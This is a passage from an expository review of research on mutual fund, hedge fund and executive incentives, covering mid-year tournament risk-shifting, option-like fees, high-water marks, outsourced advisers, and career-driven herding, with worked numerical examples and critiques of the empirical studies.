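*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (M. S. Kim, 2019) finds that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, making the relation between flows and performance less convex. Before 2000, low-ranked funds took more risk toward the end of the year, but afterward they did not. Flows to top funds are also weaker in years when the average fund does well or when funds' results are close together, and low-ranked funds shift risk less in those years. The reward for high performance and the risk-taking weakened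 together, which is better evidence for a causal link than either change alone, though much else about the industry changed around 2000.

Tay (2008), in *Time-Varying Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, reports that mid-year losers raise their risk only when economic activity is strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's finding that they raise it less when funds are performing well.

If fund flows responded linearly to performance, managers would lose one reason to gamble but still have others. In *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Ma, Tang and Wang (2024) distinguish contractual incentives from those created by flows and careers. A manager whose bonus depends on finishing in the top half has a reason to take risk even if the fund company has none. A company that hires an outside adviser adds another contract with its own incentives.

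### Why a winner might take more risk

In Basak and Makarov's model, managers who are ahead take risks and those who are behind play safe. A large number of risk-neutral managers each choose between a risky stock and a riskless bond with the same average return, and they cannot bet on the stock falling. The new money a fund receives is a convex function of how far it finishes above or below the industry average, so each manager wants that gap to vary as much as possible.

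Suppose every fund started the year with $1, the average at mid-year is still $1, and half of the industry's money is in the stock. If the stock then rises or falls by 20%, the industry average moves by 10 cents. A winner with $1.10 would move by 22 cents if it held only the stock, 12 cents more than the average, and would not move if it held only the bond, 10 cents less than the average. The stock therefore gives the winner more spread. A loser with $0.90 would move by 18 cents if it held only the stock, 8 cents more than the average, so the bond gives the loser more spread.

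In general, with average mid-year wealth $\bar{r}$ and a share $a$ of the industry's money in the stock, a manager with wealth $r$ does best to buy the stock if

$$r \ge 2a\bar{r}.$$

Winners have more money to bet with, and losers can stand out only by not holding the stock. The result depends on managers caring more about attracting money than about avoiding swings in their own wealth. In the model, more risk-averse managers hardly respond to interim rank. The result also depends on managers being rewarded for their distance from an average, with no special prize for coming first.

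Basak and Makarov point out that economists had taken it as evidence against tournament behavior when losers didn't gamble. Busse had reported that, if anything, winners raised their risk more, which is what Basak and Makarov's model predicts. But if one tournament model predicts that losers gamble and another predicts that winners do, finding either is weak evidence for tournaments in general. For a sharper test, researchers need to predict which funds will change their risk, and by how much.

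### How large a lead is worth protecting

In Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's model, equally able funds compete over two periods, and the fund with the highest total return wins a single prize. In each period, a manager chooses how much the fund's return will vary, up to a limit, but cannot change its average. The model predicts that the leader will always lock in its lead in the second period against a single rival, much as in Bronars's contests, but will do so against two or more rivals only if the lead is large enough.

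The reason is that the leader must beat the better of its rivals' results, and the more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one gets lucky. Suppose that two trailing funds are level with each other and take the maximum risk, and let one unit be the standard deviation of a fund's second-period return at that risk. The leader's chance of winning is then:

| Leader's advantage | If it takes no risk | If it takes maximum risk |
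| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 35.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 63.4% |

A fund that has no lead and takes no risk wins only if both of its rivals lose ground, which happens a quarter of the time. If it gambles as they do, it wins a third of the time. A small lead barely changes these odds, and the leader should keep gambling until its lead reaches about 0.525. Against nine rivals level with each other, instead of two, the threshold is about 1.4.

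The exact point depends on the distribution of the better rival's result. Chen and colleagues prove that the leader should take maximum risk if its position is below the most likely value of that result and lock in if it is above the median. In the three-fund example, these values are 0.51 and 0.54. Between them, the best choice depends on the limit on risk.

A lead is also safer when less time remains, because returns vary less over shorter periods. If the trailing funds' annual volatility is 6%, the standard deviation of their returns is 4.2 points over six months and 1.7 points over one month. In the three-fund example, a lead becomes worth protecting at 2.2 points at the end of June, but at only 0.9 points at the end of November.

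In the model's first period, all funds take maximum risk, because only the leader will have the option of locking in its lead and more risk gives each fund its best chance of leading. In the second period, only a leader with a large enough lead changes its risk, while the trailing funds continue to take the maximum. Brown and colleagues had attributed the difference in risk between winners and losers mostly to a response by losers.

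To test this, Chen and colleagues used daily returns for 58,419 fund-years from 1999 to 2022. They sorted the funds into twelve styles, such as large-company growth, which gave 288 annual contests. Leaders are the funds in the top 20% of their style at the end of June, and trailers are those in the bottom 20%. The table shows how much each group's annualized volatility changed from the first half of the year to the second, compared with the middle 60%. The right-hand column excludes movements due to four common factors: the whole market, company size, cheap versus expensive stocks, and recent price trends.

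| Change in percentage points of volatility | Total volatility | Without common factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | −0.421 | −0.560 |
| Trailers | −0.337 | −0.120 |
| Each extra point of lead | −0.631 | −0.620 |
| Each extra point behind | −0.200 | −0.218 |

These changes are small for funds whose total volatility averages 20%. Between the halves of a typical year, volatility fell by 1.981 points in the middle group, and the leaders' volatility fell by 0.421 points more than that.

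The estimate implies that a fund cuts its volatility by a further 0.631 percentage points for each additional point of lead. The median leader is 1.53 points above the cutoff for the top 20%, and the fund at the 95th percentile is 3.35 points above it, so the difference between their leads implies an additional cut of about 1.1 percentage points. A lead ten points larger would imply an additional cut of 6.31 percentage points, nearly a third of average volatility, but such leads are far outside the usual range.

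The results fit the model better when leaders are split by rank than when they are averaged together. From July on, the top 5% of funds cut their total volatility by 1.90 points relative to the middle group, while the rest of the top 20% made almost no change. By December, the cut was 2.27 points for the top 5% and 1.14 points for funds between the 90th and 95th percentiles. As the model predicts, funds with the largest leads made the largest cuts, and funds with smaller leads began protecting them later in the year.

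The trailing managers' cut in risk contradicts the model. They may cut risk because they fear dismissal, since *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* finds that managers take less relative risk when their jobs are less secure. The cut also fades during the autumn. From November on, the total volatility of their funds is 0.196 points higher relative to the middle group than it was in the first half, but this increase disappears when volatility is measured without the common factors.

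Mean reversion could explain part of the change in risk among both leading and trailing funds. A fund rarely gets far ahead of or behind its category without making unusually large bets in the first half. If some of that risk is temporary, it will fall back toward normal in both groups, and it will fall most for the funds furthest from the middle. The regressions do not include first-half volatility, the control that Karoui and Meier recommend.

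Chen and colleagues respond that, once the common factors are removed, there is no obvious reason for high-risk funds to be more common among leaders than among trailers. They point out that the size of the gap matters three times as much for leaders as for trailers. But the estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.264 for leaders and 0.087 for trailers. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups' average cuts is clearer, at 0.44 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, without the common factors.

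The objection by Goriaev and colleagues is also still relevant. Comparing funds within a category and year removes changes that affect the whole category. But the leading funds may have got ahead by holding the same few stocks. If those stocks later became less volatile, the leaders would seem to be reducing risk to protect their lead.

### What investors lose

Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, examined whether risk shifting costs investors money, using data on 2,335 US stock funds from 1980 to 2006. They measured changes in risk by comparing a fund's actual volatility over the past 36 months with the volatility its latest disclosed portfolio would have had over the same period. If the fund's volatility was 18% and its latest portfolio's would have been 22%, the fund has raised its risk by four percentage points. Because both figures cover the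 same months, a change in market volatility cannot create the difference.

Huang and colleagues report that 13% of the funds in their sample had raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, while 41% had changed it by less than one point. After allowing for the same four common factors, the risk increasers went on to earn an abnormal return of −2.6% a year, compared with −0.7% for the stable funds. On a $10,000 investment, the difference of 1.9 points comes to about $190 a year.

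Most of the poor performance came from funds that took on more risk specific to particular companies or industries, for example by concentrating on fewer stocks. Funds that reduced their cash or moved into stocks more sensitive to the whole market did only slightly worse. Trading costs are unlikely to be the main cause, because the losses were mostly among funds that traded little.

Huang and colleagues conclude that funds probably raise their risk because the interests of fund companies and investors conflict. Funds with higher fees gain more from each dollar they attract. Among funds with above-median expenses, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and those funds then had an abnormal return of −2.9% a year. Among cheaper funds, 10.5% did so, with an abnormal return of −1.2%. Younger and smaller funds, whose flows respond more strongly to performance, were also more likely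 to raise their risk and did especially badly afterward.

This is evidence that investors in these funds took more risk for a lower expected return, but it does not establish that the reward caused the loss. Less able managers may both change their portfolios more and choose worse stocks. The main comparison also groups funds by their change in risk, regardless of interim rank, so it cannot measure how much of the 1.9 points comes from the mid-year contest.

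The best-supported finding about that contest is that funds behind at mid-year tend to take more risk in the second half relative to funds ahead. Researchers still disagree about which group changes its behavior. Schwarz finds that trailing managers raise their risk, while Chen and colleagues find that the clearest change is that funds with the largest leads cut theirs.

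## Performance fees, stock options and the threat of dismissal

A hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for institutions and wealthy investors, usually charges a percentage of its assets plus a share of its gains. The manager refunds nothing if the fund loses money, so the performance fee grows with gains but never falls below zero.

A *call option*, the right to buy an asset at a fixed *strike price*, has the same payoff shape. If the strike price is $50 and a share is worth $60 when the option expires, the holder gains $10. If the share is worth $40, the holder lets the option lapse and gets nothing. A 20% fee on gains works like a call option on a fifth of the fund, with the fund's starting value as the strike price.

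The value of such a fee rises with volatility. If a fund's return is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average gain, counting every loss as zero, is

$$E[\max(R, 0)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\sigma.$$

A 20% share of gains is therefore worth about 0.8% of assets at 10% volatility and about 1.6% at 20%. On a $100 million fund, doubling the volatility adds about $800,000 a year to the manager's average fee without raising the fund's average return. A risk-neutral manager with no other income from the fund would double the volatility even if that lowered the average return from zero to almost −10%.

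### Why a risk-averse manager may hold back

*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models a risk-averse manager who holds an option on the assets and can change the portfolio at any time before a single evaluation date. The manager's best strategy leaves the assets worth either far more or far less than the option's strike price. But a manager who is given more options chooses a less volatile portfolio.

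A simplified version shows how both results can hold. Suppose a manager runs a $100 million fund, earns 20% of any gain and has $4 million in safe savings. The manager's utility is the square root of wealth, and the manager can take any fair gamble that does not push the fund below zero. The best gamble turns the fund into $289 million with a probability of 34.6% and wipes it out otherwise. The manager earns no fee if the fund ends below $100 million, so it is better to risk losing everything for a higher chance of a large gain. If the fee doubles to 40%, the best gamble has a smaller prize, $263 million, with a probability of 38%. The standard deviation of the fund's final value falls from $138 million to $128 million, because a manager who keeps more of each gain needs a smaller gain to become rich.

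Ross (2004) called this restraint the magnification effect. *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) contrasts it with the convexity effect, which favors gambling. Suppose an executive has $100,000 in savings and 10,000 options to buy shares at $50. If the shares trade at $60, exercising the options would bring in $100,000, and a 10% move in the share price would change the executive's wealth by $60,000, or 30%. With 20,000 options, the same move would change it by 40%. To keep the swing at 30%, the executive would have to reduce the move in the share price to 7.5%.

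Magnification matters most for an executive whose options have a strike price well below the stock price, because the executive then has something to lose. In Carpenter's model, the manager raises volatility without limit as the fund's value approaches zero. Carpenter's result also depends on the manager being unable to hedge. According to *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides on these models, a manager who could privately sell an equivalent of the option would keep the proceeds and try to make the fund as volatile as possible.

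### When losses reduce later fees

Many hedge funds have a *high-water mark*, meaning they charge a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak. Suppose a $100 million fund has equal chances of gaining or losing $20 million each year. A 20% fee on each year's gain would average $2 million a year. With a high-water mark, a fund that loses $20 million in the first year charges no fee for regaining it in the second, so the average fee in the second year falls to $1 million (ignoring the first fee's effect on the fund's value).

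A risk-neutral manager who will leave after two years should still gamble, since playing safe earns no performance fee. But if the contract has no end date, a loss delays all later fees. *High-water marks* (Panageas and Westerfield, 2009) found that even a risk-neutral manager limits risk under such a contract, by keeping a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets. This result does not require Carpenter's assumption that the manager dislikes risk. The paper concludes that option-like pay encourages risk-seeking only when the manager has a finite horizon.

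Drechsler (2014), in *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, added management fees and the possibility of dismissal. Let $X$ be the fund's value as a fraction of its high-water mark. In Drechsler's solution, the share of the fund in risky assets is proportional to

$$\frac{X-D}{X},$$

where $D$ depends on the fees, the dismissal rule and the manager's prospects elsewhere. If $D$ is zero, the share is constant, as in Panageas and Westerfield's model. Suppose investors dismiss the manager when the fund falls to half its mark, and the manager has poor prospects elsewhere. $D$ is then 0.5, and a manager whose fund falls from its mark to 75% of it cuts the risky share by a third. A manager with good prospects elsewhere can have a negative $D$. At −0.5, the same fall would raise the risky share by 11%.

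The evidence from hedge funds supports only part of this. *Tournament behavior in hedge funds* reports that managers are less inclined to raise risk after poor results if they have a high-water mark, have invested substantial amounts of their own money, or face little immediate danger of closure. High-water marks therefore seem to restrain gambling, but the threat of closure is associated with more of it, perhaps because managers near closure have little left to protect. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds* also finds that managers gamble when fund values are low, and notes that Panageas and Westerfield left out management fees and let the high-water mark reset immediately.

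### Chief executives with larger option grants

Simply comparing companies cannot show whether convexity or magnification is stronger, because boards may grant more options when they want the chief executive to pursue risky projects. Shue and Townsend therefore looked for increases in option pay whose timing was unrelated to such projects, using data from 1992 to 2010 on the chief executives of S&P 1500 companies, a broad group of listed US firms.

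Many boards set option grants for several years at a time, most often two. On a fixed-value plan, the executive receives options worth the same amount each year, and the amount typically jumps when a new plan begins. Shue and Townsend predicted the start of each new plan from the length of the executive's previous plan, because an executive might renegotiate the actual date. In the predicted years, the value of new grants rose by about 15% more than in other years. They checked whether volatility also rose more in those years.

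Their second method compares fixed-value plans with fixed-number plans, which grant the same number of options each year. A new option's strike price is normally the current share price, and its value rises in proportion to that price. If 28,128 options are worth $1 million and the share price rises by 20%, an executive on a fixed-number plan next receives options worth $1.2 million, while one on a fixed-value plan receives fewer options, still worth $1 million. Shue and Townsend used the part of this difference that came from industry-wide returns, which an executive does not control. They assume that companies with the two types of plan would otherwise have adjusted their risk to industry returns in the same way.

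The two methods rest on different assumptions but give similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, or from a typical 29% a year to about 30%. At the grant sizes of that period, convexity therefore outweighed magnification.

The executives raised volatility mainly by borrowing more. If a company has assets of 100 and debts of 20, a 10% change in the value of its assets changes the value of its shares by 12.5%. With debts of 30, the change is 14.3%. The options had a modest and mostly insignificant effect on investment.

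This is strong evidence of risk shifting, but not of a loss in expected value. Extra debt can reduce a company's taxes, and many executives may be too cautious without options. In Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options*, Shue and Townsend suggest that moderate increases in options may effectively encourage risk-taking. Pryshchepa's *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* examined the opposite change, in companies that cut option pay after a new accounting rule. Their risk fell because they closed riskier lines of business and moved into safer ones with lower market values relative to their assets. Shue and Townsend point out that the accounting rule is a less reliable test because it affected all companies at once and many of them replaced the options with shares.

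### Advisers who can lose the contract

A mutual fund company can hire an outside firm to choose a fund's investments. In *The Risk of Outsourcing*, Lee, Patel and Venkatesan (2026) argue that this arrangement contains a hidden option. The outside adviser usually earns a percentage of the fund's assets, but nothing if the fund company ends the contract. More than half of these advisers run no more than one such fund on average, and outsourced funds are 60% more likely than in-house funds to close after poor performance. Lee and colleagues treat the contract as an all-or-nothing option that pays a fixed amount if the fund matches or beats its benchmark, the market index named in its prospectus.

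They studied 4,010 US equity funds from 1999 to 2024. For each fund and year, they calculated the daily difference between the fund's return and its benchmark's, and divided the standard deviation of this difference in the second half of the year by its standard deviation in the first half. They estimated how this ratio changed with the square of the fund's lead or deficit at mid-year. The coefficient was −0.853 for in-house funds and −1.643 for outsourced ones, so the ratio was highest for funds near their benchmark and fell faster for outsourced funds as the lead or deficit grew.

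Lee and colleagues describe this as about twice as much risk shifting, but both effects are small. Being ten percentage points from the benchmark, a squared distance of 0.01, lowers the ratio by 0.016 for an outsourced fund and 0.009 for an in-house fund. If the volatility of a fund's return relative to its benchmark is normally 6%, these changes amount to 0.10 and 0.05 percentage points. The coefficients also measure only how quickly the ratio falls with distance. At the benchmark, the estimated ratio is 0.004 lower for outsourced funds than for in-house funds, well within the standard error of 0.007.

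Fund companies choose which funds to outsource, and those funds might have behaved differently anyway. To address this, Lee and colleagues instrumented for outsourcing with the number of funds a company already offered when it launched each fund. A company running many funds for its size has less capacity to manage another, so it is more likely to hire an outside adviser. With this instrument, the coefficients were −0.79 for in-house funds and −1.97 for outsourced ones.

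The method is valid only if the number of funds at launch affects later risk-taking only through outsourcing. Lee and colleagues found no link between that number and a fund's use of derivatives, which is reassuring but is little evidence about other differences in how companies supervise their funds. They also compared outsourced funds with similar in-house funds of the same style in the same year. The extra effect of outsourcing was −0.73 with one matching method and −0.62 with another, although the second estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

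Mean reversion in risk is again a possible explanation, since the main regressions do not control for first-half volatility. When Lee and colleagues assigned benchmarks at random 500 times, the in-house coefficient was still mostly between −0.39 and −0.28, a third or more of the original estimate. Managers have no reason to care about a random benchmark, so this part of the pattern probably has nothing to do with incentives. The extra effect for outsourced funds disappeared under random assignment, which is better evidence that their advisers respond to the real benchmark.

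Fund companies can add safeguards. Lee and colleagues report 62% less risk shifting, on average, where a company used at least one of three arrangements:

- **Putting the adviser's name in the fund's name.** The coefficient was −1.04 for these funds, compared with −2.88 for other outsourced funds.
- **Hiring an adviser in the same state.** This reduced the coefficient from −3.00 to −1.68, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.
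- **Hiring several advisers.** Lee and colleagues conclude that this helps when a fund is behind its benchmark. But their estimates imply a coefficient of −1.92 for trailing funds with several advisers and −1.69 for those with one, so the benefit is doubtful.

Companies choose these arrangements too, and a firm willing to put its name on a fund may have been more careful to begin with.

Lee and colleagues also found that, among outsourced funds, the fifth that increased risk the most later earned about 0.07 percentage points less per quarter than the rest, after adjusting for market factors. In-house funds with similar increases earned 0.08 points more than other in-house funds, although that difference could be due to chance. The 0.15-point gap between these results is statistically significant. It suggests that outside advisers' extra risks were worse investments than in-house managers',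 but not that the threat of dismissal was the reason.

### Whether the incentive peaks at the benchmark

According to Lee and colleagues, an outside adviser gains most from extra risk when the fund is close to its benchmark. This is true of a fee on gains, but not of an all-or-nothing reward. Suppose the gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's in the second half of the year is normally distributed with mean zero, and the adviser can double its standard deviation from 4 to 8 points. The effect depends on the fund's position at mid-year:

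| Position at mid-year | Chance of finishing ahead, 4 → 8 | Average points above benchmark (shortfalls count as zero), 4 → 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points behind | 16% → 31% | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| 1 point behind | 40% → 45% | 1.1 → 2.7 |
| Level | 50% → 50% | 1.6 → 3.2 |
| 1 point ahead | 60% → 55% | 2.1 → 3.7 |
| 4 points ahead | 84% → 69% | 4.3 → 5.6 |

An adviser who only needs to beat the benchmark gains nothing from a wider spread of possible returns when the fund is level with the benchmark, and is worse off with a wider spread when the fund is slightly ahead. A small increase in spread helps this adviser most when the fund is one standard deviation behind. If the adviser instead earns a bonus proportional to the points above the benchmark, more spread always raises the expected bonus, and raises it most when the fund is level with the benchmark.

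The option-pricing formula in Lee and colleagues' appendix gives nearly the same result for the all-or-nothing contract. It puts the peak below the strike price, and they treat that position as close enough to count as the benchmark. But with a standard deviation of 4 points, the peak is about 4 points behind the benchmark, where the adviser has only a 16% chance of keeping the contract without taking more risk.

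The data do not show a peak there. The main regression also includes the size and direction of the mid-year gap, and when the two terms are combined, the outsourced funds' risk ratio peaks about 4 points above the benchmark. A more flexible regression puts the peak at the 65th percentile of mid-year performance, which is probably also above the benchmark, since the median fund trailed by only 0.4 points. An all-or-nothing contract would reward caution in that position. The mismatch would be smaller if fund companies in practice demanded a margin above the benchmark, but Lee and colleagues offer no evidence that they do.

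The evidence on proportional bonuses fits the theory somewhat better. In *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan studied advisers' contracts with individual fund managers, using data on 3,265 US equity funds. Most of these managers earn a bonus for beating a benchmark and pay no penalty for trailing it. Funds near their benchmark at mid-year raised their risk most, but only if the manager's pay depended on performance. Funds that were extremely far behind also raised their risk, much as Carpenter's model predicts.

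Lee, Patel and Venkatesan later found the same link with performance pay among in-house funds, but not among outsourced ones. They take this as a sign that the adviser's fear of losing the contract matters more than the manager's bonus. However, their estimate for outsourced funds is too imprecise to rule out a bonus effect as large as the one for in-house funds.

### Bonuses over longer periods

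*Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers* (Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino, 2026) separated the immediate reward for performance from the effect of performance on later income. The data cover 1,573 European and offshore funds that charged performance fees between 2001 and 2010. These funds took a share of gains but refunded nothing after losses. US law, by contrast, requires a mutual fund's performance fee to fall after poor results as much as it rises after good ones, which removes the reward for making returns more variable.

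Three quarters of the funds had to beat a risky benchmark, such as a stock index, to earn the fee. On average, a dollar of return raised such a fund's expected performance fee for the period by 8.5 cents. It also raised the expected value of future fees by 20.2 cents if investors stayed for ten years, because a fund that does well has more assets to charge fees on.

Funds took more risk relative to their benchmarks when short-term incentives were stronger, but mainly where long-term incentives were weak. After a one-standard-deviation increase in the short-term incentive, a typical fund in the bottom quarter for long-term incentives raised its benchmark-adjusted volatility by 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.005 in the top quarter. Panageas and Westerfield's model suggests this is because a manager who expects to earn fees for years has more to lose from a bad result. Grégoire and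 Sotes-Paladino found no clear effect on returns, so the extra risk may not have cost investors anything on average.

Their measure of short-term incentives is how much the expected fee rises with performance, not how much it rises with spread. A fund far above its benchmark earns nearly the full fee rate on each extra dollar, but more spread would add little to its expected fee. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of convexity.

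*Portfolio manager compensation and mutual fund performance* (Ma, Tang and Gómez, 2016) seems to contradict Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan's conclusion. It covers the pay arrangements of managers at more than 3,400 US funds from 2006 to 2011. About 79% of the funds tied the manager's bonus to investment performance, measured over three years on average. Managers with such bonuses shifted risk less during the year than other managers, and those with longer evaluation periods shifted it less still. Their funds also did better, by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees.

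Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan tested whether a manager's change in risk depends on the distance from a benchmark, whereas Ma, Tang and Gómez compared how much managers shifted risk overall. Managers with performance bonuses could make smaller changes on average and still concentrate them near the benchmark. Neither study assigned contracts at random, and companies that pay for performance over several years may also choose better managers or supervise them more closely. Ma, Tang and Gómez found that their results on returns barely changed when they controlled for managers' education, a rough measure of talent, but that does not rule out differences in supervision.

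## Careers that depend on results: herding and caution

A manager's future pay depends on what employers believe about the manager's ability, which they can't observe directly and so infer from results and decisions. Economists call the resulting incentives *career concerns*. As Ma and colleagues recount, Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that concern for reputation could keep managers working in their employers' interest, while Bengt Holmström noted that it could also distort their decisions. One such distortion is too much caution.

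Employers judge a result partly by comparing it with other people's. When a fund loses 15% in a year, they are more likely to blame its manager if other funds broke even than if every fund lost as much, because they can blame a shared loss on the market. A manager who does what everyone else does can therefore fail without much damage to their reputation.

### Why copying protects a reputation

In Scharfstein and Stein's model (*Herd Behavior and Investment*, 1990), managers may ignore useful private information and copy a colleague. This can be rational for a manager who cares about reputation, though it is inefficient for society. The following example adds numbers to a simple case from Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding* (2011).

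Two managers, A and B, decide in turn whether to make an investment that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager has a 50% chance of being skilled, and nobody, including the managers, knows who is. Each receives a private hint about whether the investment will succeed. A skilled manager's hint is right 80% of the time, and an unskilled manager's is right 50% of the time. Two skilled managers see the same evidence, so they always receive the same hint, even when it is wrong. Employers see both choices and learn whether the investment was a good one. Each manager cares only about the probability employers then assign to that manager being skilled.

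Manager A does best by following the hint. After a good hint, the investment has a 65% chance of success, and employers will on average put A's chance of being skilled at 50% if A invests, compared with 40% if A declines. A's choice therefore reveals A's hint.

Now suppose that A declines and B receives a good hint. The two hints cancel out, so the chance of success is back to 50%. If employers assume that B also follows the hint, they will judge B as follows:

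| Employers' estimate that B is skilled | If the investment was good | If it was bad | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B invests alone | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| B declines, like A | 46% | 65% | 56% |

B gains by being right, but gains more by agreeing with A. Two skilled managers never disagree, so if A and B disagree, at least one of them is unskilled. B's reputation falls to 13% if B is wrong alone, but only to 46% if A is wrong too.

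B therefore declines to invest, whatever the hint. Employers who understand this learn nothing from B's choice and leave B's reputation at 50%. If B invested alone and employers took that as a sign of a good hint, B could expect a reputation of only 33% on average. If success would bring in 10 and failure would lose 8, B has passed up an investment worth 1 on average.

The result depends on skilled managers' errors being correlated. If their hints were independent, B's reputation would be 62% after a correct choice and 29% after a wrong one, whatever A had done. With even odds of success, either choice would give B an average reputation of 45%, so B would have no reason to copy A.

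Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, pointed out that this exact tie is a special case. Suppose the hints are independent but the investment starts with a 60% chance of success, and B receives a bad hint after A invests. The hints again cancel out, leaving a 60% chance of success. B's reputation will average 48% if B invests and 42% if B declines, so B copies A even without correlated errors.

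If success would earn 6 and failure would lose 10, B has now joined an investment that loses 0.4 on average. Herding is therefore not always cautious in the ordinary sense. It makes a manager's results more like those of colleagues, but the manager's results vary less only if the colleagues choose safe investments.

### Young fund managers and analysts

Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), followed 453 managers of US growth and growth-and-income funds from 1992 to 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager left a fund and either disappeared from the fund database or reappeared in charge of less money. This happened to 15.5% of managers in an average year, although some may have left voluntarily.

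Poor results increased the risk of termination more for younger managers. A return ten percentage points lower, after adjusting for market risk, raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a 44-year-old manager and by 14 for a 34-year-old.

For managers under 45, each percentage point of return below the market added about 1.7 points to the chance of termination, while each point above it subtracted only 0.3. If a young manager who is level with the market takes an even bet on gaining or losing 5 points, the chance of termination rises by 8.6 points if the bet fails and falls by 1.6 if it succeeds, an average increase of 3.5. The chance of keeping the job is thus a concave reward. Among older managers, the relationship was flatter and had no significant bend.

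Chevalier and Ellison also asked whether employers punished unusual portfolios beyond their effect on returns. They estimated how much the chance of termination changed, in percentage points, when a portfolio was one standard deviation further from the norm for its type of fund:

| Unusual feature | Age 35, behind the market | Age 35, ahead | Age 45, behind | Age 45, ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
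| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Risk not tied to the market | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the two estimates for industry mix among managers behind the market and the 5.5 for young managers are statistically significant. They suggest that employers punish an unusual choice mainly when it fails. But success does not always protect a manager. The press heavily criticized Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, for concentrating on technology stocks in 1995, even though the fund beat 80% of growth funds that year. He left after later moving into cash and bonds.

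Young managers behaved as expected given these penalties. A manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the norm, while one ten years older than average took about 7% more risk unrelated to the market. The incentives to avoid this risk and to resemble other funds partly conflict, because copying a market index would remove nearly all of it but make the portfolio unusual among growth funds.

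These comparisons are between people of different ages, so career concerns may not explain the whole difference. Older managers are the ones who kept their jobs through earlier selection, and companies may give young managers less freedom. The study also doesn't show that caution lowered returns. Chevalier and Ellison mention separate, fairly weak evidence that young managers did better than older ones. Jiang and Verardo (2018), as summarized by Ma and colleagues, found that funds that herd underperform, especially when their managers have strong career concerns. Herding may cause the underperformance, but less able managers may also be more inclined to copy.

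Stock analysts face similar penalties. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised their forecasts more often. Waiting lets an analyst see what others predict, but it makes the forecast less useful to investors.

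In a model by Prendergast and Stole, managers know how good their information is, so a young manager may act too boldly, rather than too cautiously, to appear confident. Chevalier and Ellison discuss this model but consider it more plausible that fund managers learn about their own ability at the same time as their employers do.

### When fear of dismissal outweighs the bonus

A fund manager who is behind at mid-year may want to take more risk to earn a bonus, or less risk to avoid dismissal. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, argue that the state of the stock market determines which motive is stronger. In a falling market, funds attract little new money, so a top ranking earns the manager less. More funds also close, and a dismissed manager has trouble finding another job.

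They tested this with 18,924 yearly observations of US stock funds from 1980 to 2003. They counted a year as a bear market if stocks had fallen by mid-year, as they had in seven of the 24 years. To measure the risk that a manager intended to take, they combined the fund's holdings in the second half of the year with the volatility of those stocks in the first half. This kept an unexpected rise in a stock's volatility from being counted as the manager's decision.

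In bull markets, trailing managers raised their intended risk more than leading ones. In bear markets, the best-ranked managers raised their volatility by 1.6 percentage points more than the worst-ranked, a difference of about a tenth of the average fund's risk. The pattern was significant in the predicted direction in 17 years and in the opposite direction in one. When Kempf and colleagues pooled all the years, the two effects canceled out and rank appeared not to matter.

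However, the market's direction is an imperfect measure of job security. The sorting bias that Schwarz identified could also produce this pattern, since it makes trailing managers seem to add risk after a rising market and cut it after a falling one. Using holdings removes the part of the bias caused by changes in the volatility of individual stocks, but not the part caused by funds returning to a more typical portfolio. After correcting for the bias, Schwarz found that trailing managers raised their risk in both kinds of market. The bear-market result therefore suggests career concerns but does not establish them.

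Splitting managers into winners and losers can also hide differences within each group. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* predicts a roughly U-shaped relation between past performance and risk, and finds it in a large sample. Managers well ahead of or well behind their peers are the most likely to raise their relative risk, while those in between are more careful.

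A simple dismissal rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a company fires any manager who finishes the year more than 5 points below the average fund, and a manager can double the standard deviation of the remaining return from 4 to 8 points:

| Current position | Chance of keeping the job, 4 → 8 |
| --- | --- |
| 9 points behind average | 16% → 31% |
| Level with average | 89% → 73% |
| 15 points ahead | 100% → 99% |

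A manager far behind needs a large gain to keep the job. One in the middle has a fairly safe job and would endanger it by taking more risk. One far ahead can pursue a bigger bonus with almost no danger of dismissal. An earlier version of *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* also reports that younger managers choose lower relative risk overall, as Chevalier and Ellison found. The evidence on leaders is less consistent, since Chen, Hughson and Stoughton found that funds with the largest mid-year leads cut their risk.

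### What fund managers actually lose

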